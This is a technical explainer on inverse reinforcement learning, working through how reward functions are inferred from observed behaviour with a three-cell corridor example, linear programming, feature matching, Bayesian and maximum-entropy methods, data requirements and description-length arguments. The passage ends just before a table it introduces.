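# Inverse reinforcement learning: what a reward recovered from behaviour says about an agent's goals

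## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and whose reward does it look for?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for a reward function that an agent's observed behaviour appears to maximise. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. A reward function gives each situation a number, higher for better. The method reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds, largely by trial and error, behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

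Two groups use inverse reinforcement learning to compute reward functions, but for different purposes. Roboticists want to teach machines tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Biologists, economists and others want to know what the person or animal they are studying is trying to achieve.

### From a reward to behaviour

Most work in the field uses a model called a Markov decision process. An agent acts step by step, and where it ends up next depends only on where it is now and what it does there. In a small example, the agent moves along a row of three cells, A, B and C. At each step it presses left or right and moves one cell in that direction, unless a wall at either end stops it. Pressing left in A leaves it in A, and pressing right in C leaves it in C.

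The cells are the states of this model and the two presses are its actions. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. In the corridor these are all zero or one. If the floor were slippery and sent the agent the wrong way one time in ten, that would be part of the dynamics too. The discount factor, γ, lies between zero and one and sets how much later rewards count. Here γ is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The states, actions, dynamics and discount factor make up the environment, which does not include the reward.

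A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. It can name a single action or give each action a probability. The reward function comes in several forms. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list versions that depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the next state as well. The corridor uses the simplest: at each step the agent receives the reward R of the cell it occupies. Its discounted return is then

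G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …

where s₀ is the cell it starts in, s₁ the cell it occupies one step later, and so on.

The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy. The action value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and then follows the policy. In every state, an optimal policy chooses an action with the highest action value.

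The forward problem is to find such a policy when the environment and the reward are both given. Suppose the reward is 1 in C and 0 in A and B. An agent that keeps pressing right in C collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From B the first reward arrives one step later, so the value of B is 9. A is one step further away, so its value is 8.1. The value of an action is what the agent collects if it takes that action once and then plays as well as possible. Pressing left in C earns 1 and moves the agent to B, whose value of 9 is discounted to 8.1 because it comes one step later, so the value of that action is 9.1.

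| Cell | Action value of left | Action value of right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.29 | 8.10 |
| B | 7.29 | 9.00 |
| C | 9.10 | 10.00 |

Right beats left in every row, so with this reward the optimal policy is to press right everywhere.

### From behaviour to a reward

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the reverse problem in his 1998 paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell was thinking partly of human and animal behaviour, for which nobody can simply write down the reward.

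Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the problem mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as a Markov decision process in which only the reward is missing. In the basic version, the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, assumes the policy is optimal, and looks for a reward function under which it is. Ng and Russell also treated what they called the more realistic case, in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, or recorded sequences of states and actions. For example, nobody has a driver's complete policy for joining a busy motorway lane, with an action for every contingency, but Arora and Doshi point out that there are data sets of real cars doing it.

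To infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, an observer must assume how the reward leads to the behaviour, and this assumption is called the behavioural model. If an agent that always presses right is maximising its reward, C seems to be a good place to be, but if the agent were built to minimise its reward, the same presses would suggest that C is the worst of the three cells. The original formulation assumes perfect maximisation. That is often unrealistic for people, who make mistakes and have limited information, so many later methods assume noisy maximisation, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of behavioural model as part of the problem, and doubt that any simple model could fully capture how human preferences lead to human behaviour.

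A less explicit assumption is that the agent's policy stays fixed while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and considers an agent that is still learning, whose early choices may be poor evidence of what it prefers.

Control theory and economics both have older versions of this problem. In control theory, inverse optimal control means finding a cost function that a given control rule minimises. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) traces the topic to a 1964 paper in which Kalman stated exactly when a linear rule is optimal for a standard class of problems. In economics, researchers who study revealed preference infer what people prefer from what they choose. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists who extended this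 to choices over time independently arrived at much the same equations as those used in inverse reinforcement learning.

### Four rewards that are easily confused

Suppose an engineer wants a robot that brings parcels to cell C. The intended reward is the function that would express what she wants, so it would depend on parcels arriving. But parcels are hard to detect and the robot's position is easy to read, so she trains the robot on a different reward, the training reward, which is 1 for every step it spends in C and 0 for every other step. After training, the robot presses right wherever it stands.

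The true reward is the reward function that actually generates this behaviour, if there is one. It may be the same as the training reward, but it may also differ. For example, if a lamp hung over C throughout training, the robot may have learned to head for the light. Or the robot may have no goal, only a habit of pressing right from training, in which case there is no true reward.

Suppose a stranger who knows neither what the engineer wanted nor what she coded watches the robot. He runs an inverse reinforcement learning method on what he sees and gets a number for each cell, which together make up the recovered reward.

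Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the true reward, meaning the observed agent's own rather than the one its designer intended or its trainer used. It produces a recovered reward, and Arora and Doshi warn in their basic description of the method that this may not exactly match the true one. Even if the two match, the designer may not have the agent she wanted, because the intended reward may differ from both.

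Some of these rewards do not exist for many agents. A wild bird, for example, has only a true reward and a recovered one, because nobody designed it or wrote a reward signal for it. When a human demonstrator knows what she wants and acts on it competently, the true reward and the intended reward are the same, and much of the early literature was written with this case in mind. The two differ when someone has trained the observed agent.

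The literature uses "true" inconsistently. In papers on inverse reinforcement learning, it usually refers to the reward of the agent being observed. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues study the related problem of inferring a designer's "true objective" from the reward function she wrote and the environment she wrote it for. That objective is what the designer really wanted, which this report calls the intended reward.

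### Learning a task and understanding an agent

The first use of the method is to learn a task from someone who can already do it. Some tasks have an obvious reward, such as chess, where a program can receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Driving has no such reward. The Gradient's 2018 introduction, *Learning from humans*, explains that writing one by hand would mean listing everything that matters on the road and giving each item a weight, including how much more a pedestrian counts than a stop sign. It is easier to record good drivers and let an algorithm find the weights. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known early success in which researchers recorded an expert helicopter operator's flights, estimated the operator's preferences over 24 features of flight, and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. On a much larger scale,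 Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent using a reward with 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million trips.

Apprenticeship learning can work without the expert's true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) write in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that "we may never recover the expert's reward function", but the apprentice still performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward.

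That sounds paradoxical, but the corridor shows how it can be. A demonstrator who starts in A and always presses right spends one step in A, one in B and all the rest in C. Discounting turns these stays into weights of 1, 0.9 and 8.1, so the demonstrator's return is

R(A) + 0.9 R(B) + 8.1 R(C)

for any reward on the cells at all. An apprentice who starts in the same place and also spends 1, 0.9 and 8.1 discounted steps in the three cells earns exactly the same sum. It does not matter what the three rewards are, or whether the apprentice has guessed them correctly. In larger problems features such as speed or distance from the kerb take the place of the cells, and it is enough for the apprentice to accumulate each feature in the same discounted amount as the expert. The recovered reward is a tool for producing the right behaviour. The argument does assume that the apprentice works in the demonstrator's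 environment: change the corridor, and a wrong guess about the rewards may begin to cost something.

The second use is to understand the agent itself. Ng and Russell described this use in 2000 as ascertaining what reward a natural system is optimising. Here the recovered reward is the finding. A biologist might conclude that a mouse runs to C because it likes the food there, when it is actually getting away from a draught in A. Her account reproduces every step the mouse took but gets its motive wrong. An apprentice with the same mistaken belief would still have learned the route. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction. They argue that for imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help, but for someone who wants to know an agent's motives, it is crucial that they are.

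Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe an economics study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then used those preferences to compute the effect of other tax rates. On these estimates, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. The study supports the conclusion that people would be better off only if the estimated preferences are their actual ones, rather than different preferences that fit the same purchases.

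The corridor can be posed as a problem of this second kind. An observer knows that cells A, B and C are in a row with walls at the ends, that the agent can move left or right, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that the reward depends only on the cell the agent occupies. The observer does not know the three rewards and has to infer what the agent wants from its behaviour. However often the observer places the agent in each cell, it always presses right. A reward of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere would produce this behaviour. That is the natural guess, but other rewards may also fit.

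## How is a reward computed from observed behaviour?

If an agent always maximises its reward, each of its choices shows that the action it took was worth at least as much to it as any alternative. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell combined these inequalities into one condition, which a reward function meets exactly when the observed policy is optimal for it. Methods that assume noisy maximisation use probabilities instead.

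### The optimality condition

The derivation starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it. List the rewards of all the states in a column R, and their values under the observed policy π in a column V. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next, so

V = R + γP_π V

where P_π is the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows π. Solving for V gives

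V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below one. It equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so each of its entries is the discounted number of steps that an agent starting in one state will spend in another.

Now suppose the agent takes some action a once and then goes back to its policy. That is worth R + γP_a V, where P_a holds the transition probabilities of action a. The policy is optimal exactly when no such single departure pays in any state, because if no single departure pays, a series of them cannot pay either. The agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does next, so R cancels from the comparison, and dividing by γ leaves P_π V ≥ P_a V. Cevher (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL, follows much the same steps and then substitutes the expression for V to reach Ng and Russell's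 condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a

The observer knows everything in this formula except R, and the formula is linear in R. Finding a reward therefore means solving a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and each action the agent did not take there.

In the corridor, call the rewards of A, B and C x, y and z. The observed policy presses right everywhere, and its inverse matrix is small enough to write out:

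| Starting cell | Discounted steps in A | Discounted steps in B | Discounted steps in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Multiplying each row by the rewards gives V(C) = 10z, V(B) = y + 9z and V(A) = x + 0.9y + 8.1z.

The only other action is left. In C, right keeps the agent in C and left takes it to B, so the condition requires V(C) ≥ V(B), which simplifies to z ≥ y. In A, right leads to B and left leads back to A, so it requires V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z. In B the choice is between C and A, and V(C) ≥ V(A) follows from the other two. Pressing right everywhere is therefore optimal exactly when

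z ≥ y and x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z

The second inequality compares staying in A forever, with a reward of x per step, with going to C, which gives a reward of y for one step and z for every step after that. When γ is 0.9, that first step has a tenth of the total weight.

The natural guess, (0, 0, 1), passes both tests, and so does (−1, 0, 0), the reward of the mouse escaping the draught in A. A reward of (0.95, 0, 1) fails, because an agent in A would do better to stay there than to spend a step in B, which has no reward, to reach a state with only a slightly higher reward than A.

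### Picking one reward by linear programming

All zeros also passes. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate, since every policy is optimal when nothing is worth anything. Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that pass, and they proposed two preferences. The chosen reward should make the observed action clearly better than the next best one, and it should be simple, with most states at or near zero. They put both into one objective:

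maximise (sum over states of the margin of the observed action over the next best) − λ × (sum of the absolute rewards)

subject to the optimality condition and to a cap, R_max, on the size of any single reward. Without the cap, an analyst could often increase the margins indefinitely by multiplying every reward by a larger number. The objective and the constraints are linear once the absolute values and minima are rewritten in the standard way, so a computer can solve the problem quickly even when there are many states.

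In the corridor, leaving out the common factor γ, the margins are 0.1y + 0.9z − x in A, 1.9z − 0.9y − x in B and z − y in C. They add up to 3.8z − 1.8y − 2x. With a cap of 1, the solution depends on λ as follows:

| Penalty λ | x (cell A) | y (cell B) | z (cell C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

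The natural guess appears only in the third row. The analyst changes a number from row to row, while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

Komanduru and Honorio use a different rule and get a different reward. They require every margin to be at least 1 and then minimise the sum of the absolute rewards. In the corridor this gives (−0.1, 0, 1), a liking for C with a slight dislike of A. They wanted to guarantee that the recovered reward still makes the observed policy optimal when the observer has had to estimate the dynamics from data. They note that Ng and Russell chose their criteria so that the programme would have a unique solution.

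### Matching features

The linear programme needs the agent's whole policy and a separate unknown for every state. Motorway driving has far too many states for that. Abbeel and Ng instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s, such as which lane the car is in or whether it has just hit something. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

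The discounted amount of each feature that a policy accumulates, on average, is its feature expectation, μ(π). Since the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy is w · μ(π). If an apprentice's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then for any permitted weights

|w · μ(apprentice) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(apprentice) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the fact that the length of w is at most 1. The bound covers every permitted w, including the expert's own, so it extends the exact match in the corridor to approximate ones.

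To find such an apprentice, the algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and planning for it:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

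At the end, a mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of the expert. The apprentice picks one of these policies at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a person could inspect the policies and choose a good one.

If the three cells are the features and the demonstrator starts in A, its feature expectations are (1, 0.9, 8.1). If the first policy always presses left, its feature expectations are (10, 0, 0). The unit-length weights that separate the two most widely point along their difference, (−9, 0.9, 8.1), and are about (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). The optimal policy for this reward presses right everywhere, so the apprentice matches the demonstrator exactly and the algorithm stops. The recovered reward gives A a large negative weight. If the first policy had alternated between A and B instead, the weights would have been about (−0.43,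 −0.39, 0.82), and the final behaviour would have been the same. The two rewards differ only because of the starting policy, since the demonstrator's behaviour is the same in both cases.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a considerate one and one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, and with a policy chosen by inspection, the program reproduced each style. The weights also looked sensible. A collision had a weight of −0.08 in the considerate style and +0.23 in the aggressive one. But no one had written down a true reward for any style, so the weights could not be checked against one.

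### A probability for every reward

A mouse that usually heads for C but sometimes turns back breaks the optimality condition. If the observer sees it press both right and left in C, even if it presses one of them only once, and assumes that both presses were optimal, the two must be equally good, so z must equal y and the evidence of a preference is lost.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for slips with a model of noisy maximisation. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its optimal action value, Q*(s, a), which assumes perfect play after that action:

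P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a))

The parameter α expresses how reliably the agent picks good actions. When α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it approaches perfect maximisation. The agent's choices are independent given the reward, so the likelihood of a record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of each reward is proportional to this likelihood times the reward's prior probability, which is how plausible it was before anyone watched the agent.

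This likelihood can separate rewards that the optimality condition cannot. For example, one mouse may like the food in C, with reward (0, 0, 1), while another avoids a draught in A, with reward (−1, 0, 0). With α at 1, the first mouse presses right in C with probability 0.71. The second presses right there with probability 0.5, since neither press takes it to A. If the observer sees ten presses in C, all to the right, the odds of the food hypothesis against the draught hypothesis rise by a factor of about 34. With α at 0.1, the same presses raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.5. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on α, which the observer has to supply or estimate along with the reward.

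No formula gives the posterior for a realistic problem, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their program takes a random walk through the space of possible rewards, accepting or rejecting each small step so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step would normally require solving a planning problem, but a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the program updates the policy only when it is no longer optimal.

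An analyst who wants a single reward can take the mean of the samples, which minimises the expected squared error. The return of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average return over all the candidate rewards equals its return under their mean. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore gives the highest expected return to an apprentice who is still uncertain about the reward. But the mean can misdescribe the agent. If half the probability lies on food in C and half on a draught in A, the mean is (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which describes a mouse with two mild motives, although under each hypothesis it has only one.

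Ramachandran and Amir also showed that when the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which treats rewards near zero as most likely. In this sense, the penalty λ acts as a prior belief about rewards. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian estimate was closer to the true reward than the linear programme's. The simulated agents in those tests were imperfect, which favours a method that allows for mistakes.

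It is hard to choose a prior that is neutral between policies. A common choice gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 in each state, but Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that it favours some policies over others before any data arrive. The corridor has eight policies that name one action per cell, so a neutral prior would give each a probability of 12.5 per cent. But the two inequalities hold for 32 per cent of the rewards in that range, so an observer with this prior starts with a 32 per cent probability that the agent always presses right.

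### Maximum entropy

Feature matching is also ambiguous, because many distributions over paths can produce the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the agent's counts. Entropy measures randomness, and is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely. Maximising it avoids adding any preference between paths beyond what the feature counts require.

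When actions have certain outcomes, the solution has a simple form. If f(ζ) is the total of each feature along a path ζ, and θ is the list of reward weights, then

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

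The weights that match the feature counts are also the ones that make the observed paths most probable. An algorithm can find them by climbing the log-likelihood, whose gradient is

observed feature counts − feature counts expected under θ

If the agent spends more time on fast roads than the current weights predict, the algorithm raises the weight on fast roads. When the observed and predicted counts match, the gradient is zero and the algorithm stops.

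A two-press version of the corridor shows the calculation. The agent starts in A and presses twice, which allows four paths, and only right-right ends in C. The single feature is 1 if the path ends in C and 0 otherwise, and its weight is θ. The model gives the path to C the probability e^θ / (3 + e^θ). If the agent takes that path in eight runs out of ten, the observed count is 0.8. At θ = 0 all four paths are equally likely and the expected count is 0.25, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 and θ rises. The gradient reaches zero when e^θ = 12, at θ ≈ 2.48. If the agent had taken that path every time, the gradient would have stayed positive at every finite θ and the weight would have grown without limit, implying an infinitely strong preference. In practice, programmers prevent this by adding a penalty on large weights or stopping the climb early.

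A road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues use two passes over the states instead. The backward pass starts from the possible end points and adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that can follow each action, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The forward pass starts from the agent's starting point and uses those probabilities to compute how often the agent is expected to visit each state, which gives the expected feature counts.

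They applied this to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The reward had 22 features, such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. The researchers trained the program on a fifth of the usable trips. They then gave it the start and end of each of the other 7,403 trips and compared its most likely route with the real one. On average, the two routes shared 78.8 per cent of the distance. The figure was 77.3 per cent for a model with Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood and 72.4 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. The ranking was statistically significant, but the gap between the two noisy models was small, and both were tested in the same city where they were trained.

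The 2008 method handles actions with uncertain outcomes poorly. To keep the calculation manageable, it multiplies the exponential weight of each path by the probability of the chance events along it. An action is then weighted by the average of its exponentiated reward, which is dominated by lucky outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose either a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, or a certain reward of 5. The gamble has a weight of 0.1 × e^10 + 0.9, or about 2,200, while the certain reward has a weight of e^5, or about 148. The method predicts that the agent will choose the gamble about fifteen times as often, even though its average reward is only 1.

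Maximum causal entropy, a later version, fixes this by maximising the randomness of each action given only what has happened up to that moment, so that chance outcomes are not counted as the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation in the field at the time. The gradient is still observed minus expected, and Cevher shows that it also works when a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features. The algorithm then compares how often each state-action pair occurs in the agent's behaviour and in the model's, and adjusts the network's parameters to raise the reward for pairs that occur more often in the agent's.

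### Three behavioural models compared

Lazzati and Metelli set out the three assumptions behind these methods side by side. The linear programme assumes an optimal policy. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes a softmax over optimal action values, which is the exponential rule with Q* in it. Maximum causal entropy assumes a soft-optimal policy, meaning one that maximises the discounted sum of reward plus β times the entropy of its own choices. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write the soft-optimal policy as a pair of equations:

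V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

where Q(s, a) is, as usual, the immediate reward plus the discounted expected V of the next state. The first equation replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth version that gives some credit to the second-best action. As β shrinks to zero, the smooth version turns back into the maximum and the policy becomes optimal.

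The two noisy models look alike, since both take exponentials of action values. They differ in what they assume about the future. The softmax agent evaluates each action as though it will act perfectly afterwards, and then it acts imperfectly again at the next step. The soft-optimal agent takes its later randomness into account, including the bonus it earns for it. With reward (0, 0, 1) and both α and β set to 1, the corridor gives these probabilities of pressing right:

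| Cell | Optimal | Softmax over optimal action values | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| C | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

In B, one press leads to C and the other to A, so the soft-optimal agent chooses less randomly there than anywhere else and earns its smallest randomness bonus. B is therefore slightly less attractive to it than to the softmax agent, so it is slightly less likely to leave A for B and slightly more likely to stay in C.

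Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which the two models differ widely. A driver has three equally good routes. Routes 1 and 2 share their first road and fork later, while route 3 starts on a different road. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third. Under the softmax rule, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so route 3 has a probability of one half and the others have a quarter each. On the return journey, the forks come in a different order, so the softmax probabilities change even though the routes are still equally good. If a driver really used the three routes equally often, an analyst who fitted the softmax model would have to conclude that route 3 was slightly worse.

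The same observations can therefore lead to different rewards under different models, and real agents may not follow any of the three. The taxi results suggest that the choice of model may matter little for predicting routes in the same city.

### How much data the estimate needs

So far the observer has mostly known the agent's policy or its feature counts exactly. In practice the observer estimates both from a limited number of demonstrations, and may be uncertain about the dynamics too. Komanduru and Honorio study uncertain dynamics for the optimal model. They assume that some reward makes the observed policy strictly better than every alternative by a margin, and show that the number of samples needed to learn the dynamics well enough grows roughly with the square of the number of states and with the inverse square of the margin. When the observed action can at best tie with another,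 no finite number of samples is enough, because even a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can make either action look better.

For feature matching, Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for the apprentice to come within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. With three features, γ at 0.9, ε at 1 and δ at 0.05, that is about 2,900 demonstrations. The formula covers the worst case, and in their own experiments on a large grid a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance. The way it grows is discouraging all the same. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

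*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improves the error bounds for maximum-entropy methods. It assumes a reward that is linear in known features, a soft-optimal model of the agent and n independent demonstrations of fixed length. The observer fits the reward weights by the maximum causal entropy method. The error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the agent's trajectories and those of the fitted model. The bound applies to the excess of this divergence over the lowest value that any reward in the class could achieve. Once n is large enough, the bound falls in proportion to 1/n, where earlier bounds fell in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to a tenth takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

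The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour scale that error by how much each change in the weights would alter the behaviour. In the two-press corridor, where the agent reached C in 80 per cent of runs, the weight of 2.48 has a standard error of about 2.5/√n, which is 0.25 after 100 demonstrations. For an agent that reaches C in 99 per cent of runs, the observer needs about sixteen times as many demonstrations to estimate the weight as precisely, because the agent almost never makes the mistakes that would show how strong its preference is. If two sets of weights produce exactly the same trajectories, the difference between them adds nothing to the scaled error, and no amount of data will reveal it. The theorem assumes that the features have been chosen to prevent this.

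Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can beat the 1/n rate by more than logarithmic factors when the dynamics are deterministic and some reward in the class reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. When the dynamics are random, maximising the likelihood of the agent's actions directly should use the data more efficiently than maximising causal entropy, but the problem is no longer convex, so an algorithm that improves its solution step by step may get stuck at a poor one. The maximum causal entropy objective stays convex, but chance events in the demonstrations add some extra error. It is still unknown whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to run.

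Belomestny and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is linear in known features. Their procedure first estimates the agent's action probabilities by ordinary statistical fitting, then inverts the soft-optimal equations to find a reward. Many rewards satisfy these equations equally well, and the procedure selects one by least squares. The error bounds they prove apply to the selected reward, which may not be the agent's own.

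The first half of that procedure, used alone, is called behavioural cloning. It copies the agent's action probabilities and never computes a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare it with inverse reinforcement learning and find that, with deterministic dynamics, both reach an error of order d/n when their assumptions hold. For inverse reinforcement learning, d is how many numbers are needed to describe the reward, while for behavioural cloning it is how many are needed to describe the policy. Ignoring computation, inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs less data when a few numbers can describe what the agent wants but not what it does in every state.

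## When is a reward a shorter description than the behaviour itself?

Ng and Russell wanted the reward even when the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, because they saw it as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (as quoted in The Gradient). Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list this claim as a presupposition of the field. Succinctness can be checked by counting within a single environment, while robustness and transfer concern what happens when the environment changes.

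### Counting bits

Suppose a robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and a run ends when it reaches a particular cell, the goal. A table of its policy lists one of four actions for each of the 10,000 cells, which takes two bits per cell, or 20,000 bits in total. Describing a reward of 1 in the goal cell and 0 elsewhere only requires naming the goal cell. That takes 14 bits, enough to label 16,384 cells, so the description of the reward is about 1,400 times shorter than the table.

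In the three-cell corridor, the policy takes three bits, one for each cell, and naming the goal takes two, so describing the reward instead saves only one bit. The saving grows with the number of cells because the length of the policy is proportional to that number, while the length of the goal's name grows only with its logarithm.

Both of the grid numbers need correcting, because a table is rarely the shortest way to write a policy. "Move along the row to column 70, then along the column to row 20" describes the policy for the whole open grid, and it is hardly longer than the name of the goal. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a policy's description length as the fewest bits that encode it within a chosen class of codes, and finds that policies compress well when the boundaries between regions with different actions are simple.

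The 14 bits do not fully determine the robot's behaviour. From each of the 9,801 cells outside the goal's row and column, two first moves each begin a shortest path. If the robot chooses between them without any pattern, recording its choices takes another 9,801 bits.

A goal also produces no behaviour until someone combines it with a planner, which is a program that computes good actions, and with a model of the dynamics. The dynamics can be by far the largest item. Rawat and Rust give a formula for the free numbers in each description. On this grid, a policy that may randomise has 30,000 of them, while a discount factor, a reward and an unrestricted table of transition probabilities together have 400,030,001. An open grid needs nothing like that many, because the same rule of movement holds everywhere. But suppose a wall may stand between any two neighbouring cells. There are 19,800 neighbouring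 pairs, so a map of the maze takes 19,800 bits. If the planner takes 2,000 bits, a plausible size for a very short program, the totals are:

| Behaviour to describe | Policy tables | Planner, maps and goals | Planner and goals, if the observer has the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal in one maze | 20,000 | 21,814 | 2,014 |
| 100 goals in one maze | 2,000,000 | 23,200 | 3,400 |
| The same goal in 10 mazes | 200,000 | 200,014 | 2,014 |

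For one robot in one unfamiliar maze, the table is shorter. Once there is a second goal in the same maze, it is shorter to describe the planner, the map and the two goals than to write out two tables. With ten mazes and one goal, the reward description is shorter only if the observer already has the maps. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the observer knows the environment, as in the last column, so the reward is succinct only relative to that knowledge. Similarly, "She is going to the lift" is a short and useful description of a colleague's walk for a listener who knows the building.

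A reward can be a good description of an agent that makes many mistakes, but the description length has to include those mistakes. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) describes the standard measure, a two-part code, which adds the length of the model to the length of the data given the model. Here the model is the goal, and the data are the cells where the robot departs from the best route. Naming one such cell and the action taken there takes about 15 bits. If the observer has the planner and the map, then by the bit counts above, the goal plus a list of exceptions stays shorter than the table until there are about 1,200 exceptions.

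### The reward that restates the policy

Finding a reward that fits is no achievement if every possible behaviour has one. Take any policy π that names one action per state, and define

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step and loses a point whenever it departs from π, so π is the only optimal policy. The same construction works for a robot that wanders in circles or one whose policy table was filled in by coin tosses. But writing the reward down requires recording which action earns the point in each state. On the grid, that takes 20,000 bits, the same length as the policy.

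A reward can also restate noisy behaviour without shortening it. Rawat and Rust point out that under the soft-optimal model, with β set to 1, the reward log π(a | s) fits any policy perfectly. If the value of every state is zero, the action values are log π(a | s). Their exponentials add up to one, and the logarithm of one is zero, so the assumed state values are correct. A mouse that presses right in C 74 per cent of the time gets a reward of −0.30 for right and −1.35 for left, which are the logarithms of 0.74 and 0.26.

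A fit becomes informative when the analyst restricts the rewards in advance. The corridor is small enough to check all eight policies:

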